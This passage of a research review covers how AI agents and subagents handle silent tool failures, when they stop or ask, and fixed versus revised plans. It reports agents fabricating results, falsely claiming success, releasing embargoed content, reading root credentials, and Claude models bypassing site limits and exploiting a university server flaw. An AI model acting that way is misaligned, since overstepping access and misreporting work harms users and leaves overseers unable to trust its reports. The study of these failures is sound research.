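Kraishan tested Claude Haiku 4.5, with and without its thinking mode, and added one line to the prompt asking it to check briefly after each tool call whether the result was as expected. The share of silent failures the model detected went from 60.6% to 59.6%.

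Sethi and colleagues had much more success with a different instruction. Before answering, the model had to write a line marking the retrieval OK or FAILED, and the instruction listed what counts as a failure, including empty results and unreadable text. Dishonest answers fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. Of the 688 items in the main analysis, 92 improved and one got worse.

One difference is that Sethi and colleagues gave the model a failure state it could report instead of an answer. They also tested two instructions that told the model to verify the result but named no failure state, and these reduced dishonesty only to 4.51% and 6.54%. Those instructions still cut the rate by more than half, while Kraishan's had no effect, so the failure state can't be the whole explanation.

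The rest of the difference probably comes from the data. An agent can see that a null value or a redaction mark is unusable. Kraishan's wrong numbers looked like any other numbers, so the agent had to compare one with something else it knew to catch it. Kraishan's agents were also in the middle of long tasks, while Sethi and colleagues' agents had a single value to retrieve.

Two other experiments fit this account. Kaynar and colleagues told their agents to report unavailable data and never to invent a value. Fabrication fell from 15% to 6% when the system denied permission, but went from 38% to 40% when the data was partial. ToolMaze's warning prompt lists signs of a fault, such as missing fields and unreasonable values, and includes an instruction to stop and report the failure if no route remains. With this prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on silent faults that clear on retry rose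 from 6.75% to 43.25%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 5.75% to 27.75%. MiniMax-M2.7 didn't improve at all, even though these faults are designed to be recognizable.

A prompt can therefore change how an agent handles bad data it recognizes, but it does little when bad data looks correct.

Zhu, Xie and colleagues required every reply to state a status, the evidence, any limitation and the next action. This cut false success from 22.8% to 0.8%, a reduction much like that of Sethi and colleagues, while a plain instruction to be transparent cut it to 9.3%. But both groups tested only tool calls that had failed. An agent that declared failure every time would have scored perfectly, so these near-perfect results don't show how often the agents would reject good data.

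Many developers haven't tried telling agents what to do when a tool fails, though it would be easy. Sethi and colleagues examined the standard prompts of nine widely used agent frameworks and found that none includes such an instruction.

### Checking the answer with code

Kaynar and colleagues also built a monitor that checks an answer before the agent submits it. Ordinary code looks for the answer's main values in the tool results and recomputes sums, averages and counts. A stronger model supervises the run after an error and checks that the answer addresses the question. The full monitor reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%, or to 13.4% without the model's check on the final answer. With partial data, the full monitor reduced it only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In the revenue example, 32,000 is the correct sum of the rows that the agent received, so recomputing the sum doesn't reveal the problem.

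### Subagents whose reports nobody checks

A subagent probably accepts partial data much as these single agents do, but another model then relies on its report. An orchestrator that receives a revenue figure of 32,000 doesn't see the truncated table, so it is even less likely than the subagent to notice the problem. If a subagent fabricates a result after an error message, the orchestrator never sees the error, and a system that replans only when it detects errors won't replan.

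The assignment may add to the pressure to give an answer. A subagent that has to return a number in a fixed format is in a similar position to an agent whose user insists on a choice. Sethi and colleagues found the highest rate of dishonest answers, 24.7%, under the standard prompt of CrewAI, a framework for building teams of agents. That prompt demanded a final answer more firmly than the others they tested. The test used only one model and one tool call, so this is only weak evidence.

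Some reports are wrong because they claim more than the agent's check established. *Incident-Arena* (2026) describes a test in which an outside process reintroduced a database fault about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported the fault as resolved after a test write succeeded in the short interval before the fault returned. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent that tested a plugin's start-up with a stand-in for the real client and told the user that the plugin would start normally. The user's next attempt to start it hung.

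Having another model read an agent's report may not be enough to catch a false claim of success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often agents claimed to have finished a task when the state of the environment showed they hadn't, and found rates from 13% to 89% depending on the model. Language model judges tended to accept a confident closing message as evidence of success.

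Requiring agents to gather evidence before they claim success looks more promising. In *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), agents built computer-aided designs. In a single pass, 22 of 156 attempts produced a valid 3D shape that the agent declared finished but that failed at least one correctness check. The number fell to 5 when agents could measure the design and had to do so before claiming success. It was 14 with the same measurements but a looser rule for claiming success, which suggests the stricter rule itself helped, although the difference between 5 and 14 could be due to chance.

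An orchestrator also has some advantages over a single agent. It may receive contradictory reports, which can alert it to an error, and it can reassign work, as Feng and colleagues' system did when a subagent lost a tool. Experiments that corrupt the information agents exchange could show how often these advantages help. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) changes a single fact or number while keeping the text fluent, and *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) injects faults into the messages between agents.

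Without such protection, even occasional fabrications add up. Suppose a job uses ten subagents, each with a 10% chance of a tool fault, and they fabricate after a fault as often as Kaynar and colleagues' agents did. If the faults are independent, about 16% of jobs will contain at least one fabricated report.

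## Do subagents stop, ask, or hand the problem back?

An agent that meets a problem it can't solve may stop, ask for help, or try to work around it. A subagent's obvious source of help is the orchestrator that assigned its work, but much of the research on stopping and asking covers single agents that work for a user.

### When agents should stop

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated work environments. One task in each pair can be done as written. The other has a single change to the request, the tools or the data that means the agent should not go ahead. To pass the second task, the agent must *abstain* by ending with an explicit refusal or a question. Stopping partway without either doesn't count. If the task involves an action that changes something, such as sending an email, the agent must also not take that action.

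An agent can detect five of the benchmark's eight kinds of problem from the request or the list of tools, and the other three only after it starts work. The table averages the published results for the 17 models. It covers only pairs in which the agent did the ordinary task correctly, to separate restraint from ability.

| Problem | When it appears | Agent abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient tools | Before starting | 78 |
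| Tool failure | During the run | 76 |
| Emergent risk | During the run | 72 |
| Missing parameter | Before starting | 63 |
| High-stakes action | Before starting | 52 |
| Ambiguous action | Before starting | 48 |
| Conflicting constraints | Before starting | 37 |
| Conflicting evidence | During the run | 32 |

Across all pairs, agents passed 80.6% of the ordinary tasks and 59.1% of those that called for abstaining. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that abstained correctly more often than it acted correctly.

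Agents abstained most often when a tool was absent or broken, and least often when two sources disagreed. In one task with conflicting sources, a file's own data gave its version as 2024 while a registry listed 2025. A tool error is obvious to an agent, but it finds a conflict only if it compares two results that each look fine. The abstention rate for broken tools was 76%, whereas no model exceeded 9% on ToolMaze's dead-end tasks. The two benchmarks use different tools and scoring rules, so neither number is a general rate of stopping.

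In 74% of the cases where agents failed to abstain from a task that went wrong during the run, the problem had already appeared in a tool result. Some of these agents presumably overlooked it, but others mentioned it and continued. For example, GPT-5.4 read out a label marking a document as confidential and embargoed, then produced the protected content.

Some agents noticed a problem only after they had acted. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook, seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Agents were also no more careful with tasks that involved changing something than with tasks that only asked for information. Three models tried to transfer $5 million, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

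In 19.7% of the runs that called for abstaining, the agent went ahead. In another 17.8%, it took no forbidden action but never said there was a problem, and in 2.6% it acted and then claimed to have held back. If subagents behave the same way, an orchestrator would often receive a report that gives it no reason to change the plan.

### How seldom agents ask

AgentAbstain counts refusals and questions as the same thing, but *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts questions separately. It adapts 48 computer tasks and has seven versions of each. One version has complete instructions. In the other six, the goal, the context (such as which files to use) or the constraints (such as which data is off limits) are either ambiguous or missing. Five models each attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

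| Instructions | Agent asked (%) | Task completed (%) | Completed within the constraints (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | – | 77.0 | 76.5 |
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2 | 25.9 | 25.0 |
| Goal missing | 31.8 | 13.8 | 12.5 |
| Context ambiguous | 11.7 | 30.4 | 27.8 |
| Context missing | 15.6 | 21.0 | 19.4 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 5.8 | 72.3 | 33.7 |
| Constraints missing | 4.9 | 77.5 | 0.0 |

A missing goal hinders agents because they have nothing definite to produce. When a constraint was missing, agents finished the task as often as they did with complete instructions. They asked a question in only 4.9% of those runs, and they broke an unstated rule in every run where they finished the task.

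The score of zero is harsh, since an agent can't be expected to follow a rule it never received. But some of the rules covered things a careful worker would ask about. In one task, GLM-5.3 had to create a storage bucket. It read the account's root credentials in all three runs with the rule removed, and in none of the three runs with complete instructions.

Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues took each run in which an agent asked a question and replaced its result with the same system's success rate under complete instructions. Success with a missing goal then rises from 12.5% to 36.6%, but with missing constraints it rises only from 0% to 3.2%. The second gain is small because agents asked in only 4.9% of those runs. They would have succeeded in 64.8% of the runs where they asked, and $0.049 \times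 0.648 \approx 0.032$.

How often agents asked also depended on the harness. Averaged over the six incomplete versions, they asked in 26.6% of runs in the NullClaw harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. DeepSeek-V4-Pro asked in 47.3% of its runs in NullClaw but only 3.0% in OpenClaw. GPT-5.6 Sol asked less often in NullClaw (10.5%) than in OpenClaw (19.4%). A developer therefore can't look up one fixed rate of asking for a model before using it as a subagent.

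### Getting around the obstacle

In October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on cases where its Claude models acted on real websites in ways nobody intended. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, most of the behavior occurred when Claude couldn't finish the task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

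Several of these cases are plan breakdowns. In one, a model had to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident, and the model submitted the real form instead. In another, a university's public analysis tool returned an error. Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw that let it run commands on the university's server, and used that flaw to complete the calculation.

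Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal. The report collects actions that went wrong, so it can't show how often Claude stops when it should. Training may be part of the cause. *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026), a Russian account of the report, mentions that Anthropic is reviewing its training environments so that they don't reward models for getting around limits.

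An agent also needs a way to stop. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* describes a test in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 faced a task that had become impossible. The model tried to exit eight times, couldn't, and went on looking for other ways to finish.

### What a subagent can send back

A stuck subagent's options depend on what the system lets it send to the orchestrator. *E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the more restrictive systems. Its orchestrator sets one intermediate goal at a time, plans the steps towards it and gives each step to a subagent. A subagent that can't finish its step must reply "FAILED" with a reason. It can't ask a question or request another tool and then carry on.

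The reason for the failure may not reach the orchestrator intact, because another model call first condenses the results of all the steps into a short summary. Its instructions are to omit errors unless they affect the answer, but also to note what is missing when a step has failed. The orchestrator uses these summaries to choose its next goal. If a summary omits that a file was unavailable, the orchestrator may assign the same step again instead of looking for another source.

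This system still beat its strongest rival by 0.7 to 3.8 points on seven benchmarks. They cover mathematics, household chores, shopping and research questions, but none sends the agents new events partway through, so they test the channel only lightly.

Magentic-One depends less on subagents reporting that they are stuck, because its orchestrator checks progress every round and records the results in a *progress ledger*. These checks can lead to a new plan even if no subagent has reported a failure. But the orchestrator judges progress from what the subagents send back, so a confident but wrong report can make a stalled job appear to be making progress.

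POrchestra, the system built by Feng and colleagues, has a much wider channel. Each subagent starts with a goal, background information, a set of tools and a budget of steps. At any point it can submit its result, give up, or pause and ask the orchestrator to change any of the four. The message it sends has three parts:

- *status*: what the subagent has found and what is holding it up;
- *request*: the change it wants;
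- *evidence*: the tool results that support the request.

In research tasks, the subagent has to quote the tool's output word for word as evidence, or state that there is none. This lets the orchestrator see the result behind a claim, which ordinary reports leave out. The subagent could still choose its quotations badly or fail to notice that a result is wrong.

The orchestrator can then revise the assignment, end the subagent's work, start a new subagent or finish the whole task. If it revises the assignment, the same subagent continues with its full history and a record of what changed. In Magentic-One, a new plan would clear that history.

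### Does being able to ask help?

Feng and colleagues compared POrchestra with other systems on 128 Gaia2 scenarios. Two of the others plan a team in advance and keep it fixed. Three can change the team during the job, but only when a subagent finishes or a preset condition is met. ReAct is a single agent. The table shows the percentage of scenarios each system completed with each of three subagent models. The last column covers the 32 "adaptability" scenarios, in which messages or events change what the agent should do.

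| System | When the team can change | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini-3-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Adaptability, mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POrchestra | Whenever a subagent asks | 47.7 | 53.9 | 55.5 | 40.7 |
| AOrchestra | When a subagent finishes | 39.8 | 39.8 | 43.0 | 22.6 |
| Orchestra-o1 | After a round of subagents | 34.4 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 25.0 |
| MAS² | After a set trigger, such as an error | 24.2 | 38.6 | 26.6 | 12.5 |
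| Skill-MAS | Never | 16.4 | 26.6 | 24.2 | 3.1 |
| AutoAgents | Never | 20.3 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 0.0 |
| ReAct | No team | 33.6 | 46.9 | 44.5 | 29.2 |

The fixed teams did far worse than a single agent, and AutoAgents failed every adaptability scenario with all three models. AOrchestra and Orchestra-o1, which re-form the team between subtasks, roughly matched the single agent overall. Delegation alone brought no gain on these tasks, probably because it creates gaps of its own. A subagent may have only part of the user's request, which a single agent always has in full.

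POrchestra's lead over the single agent, ReAct, may partly reflect a difference in models. Every team used Gemini-3-Flash as its orchestrator, even when its subagents ran on a DeepSeek model, whereas ReAct used the DeepSeek model alone. The two systems used the same model only in the Gemini column, where the lead is smallest, at 7.0 points or nine scenarios, and could be due to chance. POrchestra and AOrchestra used the same models throughout, and POrchestra leads by at least 7.9 points in every column.

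POrchestra's advantage nearly disappears in programming. On 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified, it fixed one more than the best rival with each of the three models, while on GAIA's research questions it led by 1.8 to 7.9 points. This fits the idea that asking is most useful when the task itself changes, but Feng and colleagues also gave different instructions for the programming tasks, telling subagents to deal with ordinary errors and failed tests themselves before asking for anything.

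Asking didn't make the system more expensive overall. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash on Gaia2, POrchestra cost 36% less per task than ReAct. Gaia2 has 101 tools, and a subagent that receives only the few it needs reads much less text at every step.

### Requests compared with errors and regular check-ins

To test whether the requests themselves explained the gain, Feng and colleagues replaced them with fixed rules. One version called the orchestrator only when a subagent finished or hit an error. Three others called it every 5, 10 or 20 steps.

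They first compared recovery after the loss of a tool. In this test, POrchestra recovered in 92% of cases, with an average delay of 1.67 steps. More frequent regular check-ins led to recovery more often and to faster responses, but they added more overhead. If a problem can arise at any moment, a check every 5 steps comes about 2.5 steps late on average, and a check every 20 steps comes about 10 steps late.

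A missing tool is probably one of the easier problems for a subagent to notice, because any attempt to use it fails. The 92% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to tools that return wrong data, which agents often accept without comment.

On full Gaia2 scenarios, frequent check-ins improved the adaptability results but could lower overall success, which Feng and colleagues attribute to the interruptions. The error rule, by contrast, missed task changes that arrived by email, because they are not errors. POrchestra did better overall than any of these versions.

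They also switched off one kind of change at a time:

| Change that the orchestrator could no longer make | Drop in Gaia2 success (points) |
|---|---|
| The subagent's task | 10.2 |
| Its background information | 7.8 |
| Its tools | 7.1 |
| Its budget of steps | 6.3 |

POrchestra beat the single agent by 11.0 points with the same subagent model. Without the ability to change the task, it would be almost level with the single agent. The order of the other three is less certain because they are within two scenarios of each other.

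Removing any one of the three parts of the message also lowered success, and removing the evidence lowered it the most. Without the evidence, the orchestrator has no tool results to check the subagent's account against.

### The cost of waiting

Feng and colleagues give a short argument for why help often comes too late when the orchestrator has to wait for a subagent to finish. Suppose that a subagent works for $H$ steps before control returns, and that a problem arises at time $\tau$, which is equally likely to be any point in the run. The orchestrator can respond only at the end, so the delay is $H - \tau$. This is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $H$. If help is useful only within $d$ steps of the problem, then for $d \le H$

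$$\Pr(\text{help in time}) = \Pr(H - \tau \le d) = \frac{d}{H}$$

Longer runs make this smaller, so if a subagent needs at least $H$ steps to do coherent work, such a system can achieve $d/H$ at best.

If $d = 3$ and $H = 15$, help arrives in time only if the problem arises in the last 3 of the 15 steps, which has a 20% chance of happening. The average wait is 7.5 steps. For a run of 30 steps, the default budget in POrchestra's research and Gaia2 tasks, the chance falls to 10%. Developers could shorten the runs, but then each subagent would have fewer steps to do its work.

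The argument assumes that the subagent keeps going until its run ends, but many systems let it finish early. For example, a subagent that replies "FAILED" at step 4 returns control at once. The bound therefore applies to subagents that don't notice the problem, or that notice it and carry on.

A channel for requests removes this limit, but help can still come late, because the delay is now the time the subagent takes to realize that it needs help and ask for it. In the example, the channel does better than the bound if subagents ask within three steps in more than one in five cases and the orchestrator's reply is useful.

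### Twenty-six actions before a question

The delay was much longer in the run about Greenland's population, where the answer had to be the 2020 estimate that Wikipedia gave on January 1, 2021. The subagent could only run searches and read web pages. After its second search returned an estimate for 2024, it used another 22 actions to continue the search, adding dates, restricting results to Wikipedia and trying terms for old versions of a page. In its 25th action, it read the current Wikipedia article, which gave figures for 2022 and 2025. Its 26th action, a search, found nothing.

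The 27th action was a request for access to old versions of the page. The orchestrator kept the goal but added a tool for running code and an example of how to query Wikipedia's page history. The next action returned 56,081, and the subagent reported 56,000, which was correct.

Once the subagent had the right tool, it found the number in one action. It could have asked for the tool after its second search, when it first saw a figure for the wrong year. But most searches returned something, and another wording might always have worked, so nothing had clearly failed. The subagent was also near the end of its default 30 steps when it asked. Its prompt included a warning about the budget and advice to request more steps before running out, so the shrinking budget may have led it to ask for the tool.

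The reply also shows a risk, because the subagent received the ability to run code in order to look up one number. Feng and colleagues advise keeping requests within explicit limits on what the system may authorize, with human oversight where the consequences are serious. A request at least gives someone the chance to refuse, unlike Claude's workaround on the university server.

### Three requests about a reservation

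In the Gaia2 run that depended on a client's reply within three minutes, the user wanted not only the cab but also an event scheduled at a wine bar, an email sent to the client (Deniz Öztürk) and, if she confirmed, a message sent to a group of staff.

The orchestrator assigned the subagent only two tasks, creating the event and sending the email. The assignment didn't mention waiting for a reply, and the subagent had no tools for booking cabs or messaging groups. The subagent did both tasks, and then a message arrived from someone called Nalani.

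The subagent reported the message and asked whether it mattered. The message didn't matter, but the question prompted the orchestrator to add the missing half of the task and the tools for it. The next message, from Aurelia, led to a second request. The orchestrator told the subagent to check whether Deniz, or someone on her behalf, had confirmed.

The third message was an email from Deniz. By then, the subagent believed the three minutes were over, and it asked the orchestrator whether to read the email or stop. The orchestrator told it to read the email and continue if Deniz had confirmed. She had confirmed, so the subagent booked the cab, created the group and sent the message. Gaia2's checker accepted the run.

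AOrchestra, which can change its team only when a subagent finishes, failed the same scenario. Its first subagent scheduled the event, sent the email, asked for a 180-second wait and concluded that no confirmation had come. A second subagent checked the inbox and the sent mail and reached the same conclusion, and no agent booked the cab.

Feng and colleagues chose this pair of runs as an illustration, so the runs support only limited conclusions. AOrchestra's subagents waited and checked the inbox, so they may have missed the reply for some reason other than the lack of a channel for questions. In POrchestra's run, the most useful change came after an email unrelated to the task. The interruption gave the orchestrator a reason to look again at the assignment, which had a gap from the start.

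### Gaps that the orchestrator creates

Some requests are for information the orchestrator already had. In another Gaia2 run, the task was to find the postal code with the lowest property crime rate and save the lofts there. The orchestrator had the rates for 18 postal codes when it asked a subagent to look up the other 12 and compare all 30. It said that many rates were already known but didn't include them.

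The subagent found that the lowest of its 12 rates was 12.17, and it asked for the missing rates before saving anything. One of them was 3.44, so an agent that answered with only the 12 it had would have saved lofts in the wrong area.

The orchestrator's reply can also make things worse. In another run, a subagent asked for help finding an official website, and the orchestrator suggested a domain name it had not checked. The subagent searched that site, found that it belonged to an essay-writing service, and eventually ran out of time.

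Feng and colleagues use cases like these to train the orchestrator. The model that traces problems back to the orchestrator's decisions also writes a hint on how to improve each faulty decision. Training then moves the orchestrator towards the choices it would have made with the hint. A small orchestrator, Qwen3.5-9B, scored 49.2% on Gaia2 with this training and 46.1% when trained without the hints. The gap was wider on the adaptability scenarios, where it scored 37.5% and 29.7%. Requests can therefore improve later assignments as well as the current run, though these scores come from at most two runs of each version.

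### Asking without instructions to ask

POrchestra's subagents ask because Feng and colleagues instruct them to consider it whenever they meet an obstacle they can't resolve on their own, such as an unclear task or a missing tool. All three requests in the reservation run followed the stricter Gaia2 rule about reporting new notifications.

The results therefore show how well a team can do when its subagents have both a channel and instructions to use it. Feng and colleagues observe that strong models can often recognize when their approach needs to change. But none of their comparisons keeps the channel but removes the instructions, so the contribution of each is unknown.

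Subagents in other systems sometimes ask. In the MAST traces, the Spotify agent asked its supervisor for an access token, but in a different run the phone agent never passed on the username format it knew. These two examples don't show how often either behavior occurs.

The AM-Bench results come closest to showing how often agents ask, and they cover agents that could question a user or controller. In most runs with incomplete instructions, the agent asked nothing. That rate may not hold for subagents, because moving DeepSeek-V4-Pro from one harness to another changed how often it asked by a factor of about 16.

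## Does revising the plan at every step beat a plan fixed in advance?

Revising the plan at every step does not generally beat a plan fixed in advance. In the largest controlled comparison, which used questions about databases and Wikipedia, agents that wrote a full plan and revised it only after a failure were about as accurate as agents that planned one step at a time. They also typically read less than half as much text. On simulated household chores, plans that agents could revise beat plans they couldn't by 3.5 to 11.2 percentage points, but on software bugs, the unrevised plans did better with two of three models.

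### Early results for interleaving

ReAct became known for its results on ALFWorld's text-based household chores and on WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to buy a product that fits a written request. Yao and colleagues reported that their best ReAct agent completed 71% of the ALFWorld tasks, compared with 45% for an agent that acted without writing out its reasoning and 37% for an earlier system called BUTLER. In 40% of WebShop tasks, ReAct bought a product that met every requirement.

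These comparisons don't include a plan fixed in advance. The agent that scored 45% also read each result before choosing its next action, so the 26-point gain comes from the written reasoning.

AdaPlanner (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) writes a full plan and then refines it using feedback. According to Oota and colleagues, it completed 91.8% of ALFWorld tasks with GPT-3 and 80.6% with GPT-3.5. ReAct had reached 78.4% with a GPT-3 model, about 13 points below AdaPlanner's GPT-3 result, but AdaPlanner also had six expert demonstrations to learn from. ADaPT, published later that year, splits a task into smaller ones only when needed. *Reflect before Act* (2025) reports that its newer method beat ADaPT by 24% and ReAct by 32% on WebShop. If these are percentage points, ADaPT beat ReAct by about 8 points.

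AdaPlanner and ADaPT both plan further ahead than ReAct does. Their results support revising a plan during execution, but they don't show that an agent should plan only one step at a time.

Scores from different studies are also hard to compare. *Towards Autonomous Agents* (2024) mentions difficulty reproducing the original ReAct results. *Reflect before Act* gives ReAct 80% on ALFWorld, while Oota and colleagues measured between 11% and 54% with three models from 2026. Part of the difference may be that the 2022 ReAct prompts contained worked examples and that Oota and colleagues allowed only 24 actions. Scores for the same design on the same benchmark vary far more than most designs differ from one another, so only comparisons within a single study are useful.

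### Early results for planning ahead

Xu and colleagues made such a comparison in 2023 by running ReWOO and ReAct on GPT-3.5 with the same tools and example questions. The table also gives the better result from two methods that answer without tools.

| Questions | ReAct (%) | ReWOO (%) | Best without tools (%) | ReAct tokens | ReWOO tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 40.8 | 42.4 | 41.6 | 9,795 | 1,986 |
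| TriviaQA | 59.4 | 66.6 | 80.6 | 4,213 | 1,341 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 62.0 | 62.4 | 67.4 | 1,874 | 1,089 |
| StrategyQA | 64.6 | 66.6 | 64.6 | 1,686 | 1,287 |
| PhysicsQuestions | 64.1 | 66.0 | 62.2 | 2,163 | 1,226 |
| SportsUnderstanding | 58.6 | 61.3 | 68.0 | 1,720 | 854 |

ReWOO used 64% fewer tokens in total than ReAct. Xu and colleagues report an average accuracy gain of 4.4 percentage points, but their table shows a gain of 2.6 points, or about 4.5% in relative terms. Nearly half of that gain comes from TriviaQA, where the model did best with no tools, and the lead in physics is one question out of 53. Their questions about the 2023 State of the Union address are a better test, because the model couldn't answer them well from memory. ReWOO scored 70.2% on these, compared with 64.8% for ReAct, and used 43% fewer tokens.

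Xu and colleagues read 100 failed HotpotQA runs each from ReAct and ReWOO to see why ReWOO did better, even though it fixes its plan before seeing any results. Bad reasoning appeared in 76 of the ReAct failures and 51 of the ReWOO ones. In 18 of the ReAct runs, the agent exceeded GPT-3.5's limit of 4,096 tokens. Current models can read far more, so that part of ReWOO's advantage has mostly disappeared. But useless search results played a part in 29 of the ReWOO failures and only 20 of the ReAct ones. For example, ReWOO might plan to look up a person on Wikipedia and then extract their age from the result, without knowing whether the result would contain an age.

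The ReWOO paper tested what happens when every tool returns "No evidence found." ReAct's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 40.8% to zero, and it often switched back and forth between two broken tools until it reached the token limit. ReWOO still answered 13.2% correctly. Since the tools supplied nothing, those answers must have come from the model's own knowledge, so they don't show recovery in the usual sense.

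Xu and colleagues concede that planning ahead becomes impractical when the planner knows little about its surroundings. Their example is an ALFWorld task to put a vase in a safe, in a room with 26 other places the vase could be. A fixed plan has to include all 26. If each place is equally likely, an agent that stops searching when it finds the vase visits 13.5 on average.

Planning ahead can also save time. LLMCompiler, by Kim, Moon and colleagues, appeared later in 2023 and runs independent tool calls in parallel, which requires specifying several calls at once. If all calls take equally long, this speeds up execution by a factor equal to the plan's breadth (its number of steps divided by its depth). The speedup is only 4/3 for the question comparing Google with Instagram's parent company, but 5 for five unrelated lookups.

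Plan-and-Act, which Erdogan, Lee and colleagues published in 2025, trains the planner and the executor separately. Oota and colleagues list its WebArena scores as 45.7% with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 48.2% with QwQ-32B. In their own runs on 204 WebArena tasks, plain ReAct with DeepSeek-V4 scored 45.5%. The models and tasks differ, so these figures don't show which design is better.

### Full plans with replanning on demand

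Otani and colleagues varied little except how far ahead the agent planned. One prompt asked the model for the entire plan, and the other asked for one action at a time. Both setups had the same tools, the same ten worked examples, and the same limits of 30 tool calls and eight retries. The researchers ran each of 3,044 questions three times and tested four models.

About two thirds of the questions require a chain of database operations. KQA Pro has 27 tools for this, while GrailQA, WebQSP and GraphQ share a set of seven. The other questions come from HotpotQA and are asked alone or in bundles of up to five. For these, the agent has one tool for searching Wikipedia and another for reasoning.

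The table shows the accuracy of step-by-step planning minus that of full plans with replanning on demand, in percentage points. The last column shows how many times as much input step-by-step planning used, as a range across the four models.

| Questions | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-235B | Gemini-3-Flash | Input ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQA Pro | +0.2 | +1.1 | +1.4 | −3.8 | 2.7–4.7 |
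| GrailQA | +0.1 | −2.3 | +1.7 | −15.4 | 1.6–3.6 |
| WebQSP | −2.2 | −1.2 | +0.4 | −1.6 | 3.1–3.7 |
| GraphQ | +0.5 | −0.2 | −2.6 | −17.2 | 1.3–3.5 |
| HotpotQA | +3.2 | −1.2 | +9.8 | −2.6 | 1.4–1.9 |

In 17 of the 20 cases, step-by-step planning and a plan fixed in advance are within 4 points of each other. Excluding Gemini-3-Flash, step-by-step planning leads by an average of 0.6 points. The median ratio of step-by-step input to fixed-plan input is about 2.5. The ratio is highest on KQA Pro because the step-by-step agent has to send the descriptions of all 27 tools at every step.

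Full plans save less money than the input ratio suggests, because they usually involve more output, which costs more per token. With GPT-4.1-mini on HotpotQA, full plans cut input by 31%, but the total saving is 19% if output costs four times as much as input. Otani and colleagues write that both reasoning models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash, also produced less output with full plans, but their figures show this only for GPT-5-mini. Gemini-3-Flash produced 1.4 to 3 times as much.

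It would be natural to expect step-by-step planning to pull ahead on more complicated questions. Otani and colleagues tested this with a logistic regression:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_d d + \beta_b b + \beta_s s + \beta_{ds}\,ds + \beta_{bs}\,bs + \dots$$

Here $P$ is the probability of a correct answer, $d$ and $b$ are the depth and breadth of the correct plan in standard deviations, and $s$ is 1 for step-by-step planning and 0 for full plans. The omitted terms account for the type of question. $\beta_{ds}$ would be positive if step-by-step planning worked better with long chains, and $\beta_{bs}$ would be positive if it worked better with many branches.

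Under both designs, more complex questions were less likely to be answered correctly. For GPT-4.1-mini on KQA Pro, a one-standard-deviation increase in depth roughly halved the odds of a correct answer. The coefficients $\beta_{ds}$ and $\beta_{bs}$ measure how step-by-step planning changes the effect of complexity. Only seven of their 24 estimates were statistically significant, and six of those were negative, meaning that complexity reduced the odds of a correct answer more under step-by-step planning.

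"Accuracy parity," the abstract's term for the overall result, fairly describes the averages but obscures differences between cases. The estimate of $\beta_s$ significantly favored step-by-step planning in three of 12 cases and full plans in another three. Step-by-step planning helped most for Qwen3 on HotpotQA, where it multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.6.

With the stricter tools, which no longer corrected wrong field names and returned only one search result, full plans lost an average of 3.5 points and step-by-step planning lost 4.9. Without Gemini, full plans lost 3.5 and step-by-step planning lost 3.3. Step-by-step planning therefore had no advantage when more calls failed. However, these failures mostly produced empty results, which trigger replanning on demand, so tools that returned plausible wrong answers would have been a harder test for full plans.

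Repeated calls may have contributed to Gemini's large losses. When it planned step by step, it made the same call with the same arguments at least twice on 29% of GrailQA questions, compared with 2% when it wrote full plans. With the strict search on HotpotQA, the figures were 67% and 14%. One question asked which of two film directors, John Schlesinger or Barbara Albert, was also a writer and producer. The step-by-step agent searched for Schlesinger four times, the last two times in the same words. The agent with a full plan included searches for both directors and reworded the remaining searches each time one failed.

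Otani and colleagues suggest that having to write out all the remaining steps makes the model reconsider its strategy. This is plausible, but repetition doesn't always lower accuracy much. GPT-5-mini repeated itself on 40% of HotpotQA questions and lost 1.2 points, and Gemini repeated itself most on HotpotQA, where it lost only 2.6 points.

### Were earlier comparisons unfair?

Otani and colleagues argue that full plans are considered brittle partly because many studies tested them without any way to recover from a failure. Comparing such plans with an agent that alternates between planning and acting therefore measures the combined effect of how far ahead the agent plans and whether it can recover.

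The argument is sound, but their experiment doesn't show how much recovery matters, because they didn't test full plans without replanning. Their results would look much the same whether replanning fixed many failures or was seldom needed for these questions. The ReWOO results suggest it is seldom needed, at least in question answering, because ReWOO couldn't add steps to its plan and still slightly outperformed ReAct.

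With recovery, the model can rewrite its full plan up to eight times, so the plan is no longer fixed in advance. The finding that it performed as well as step-by-step planning therefore supports replanning on demand, but doesn't show how well a plan that is never revised would do.

### The same tasks with and without revision

Oota and colleagues compared plans with and without revision by making the agent try every task with each of their four kinds of plan, whichever kind the model would have chosen. The table compares predefined plans, which the agent never revises, with sequential plans, which a further model call can change after each subtask. A subtask may take several actions. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three runs, and includes plain ReAct for comparison.

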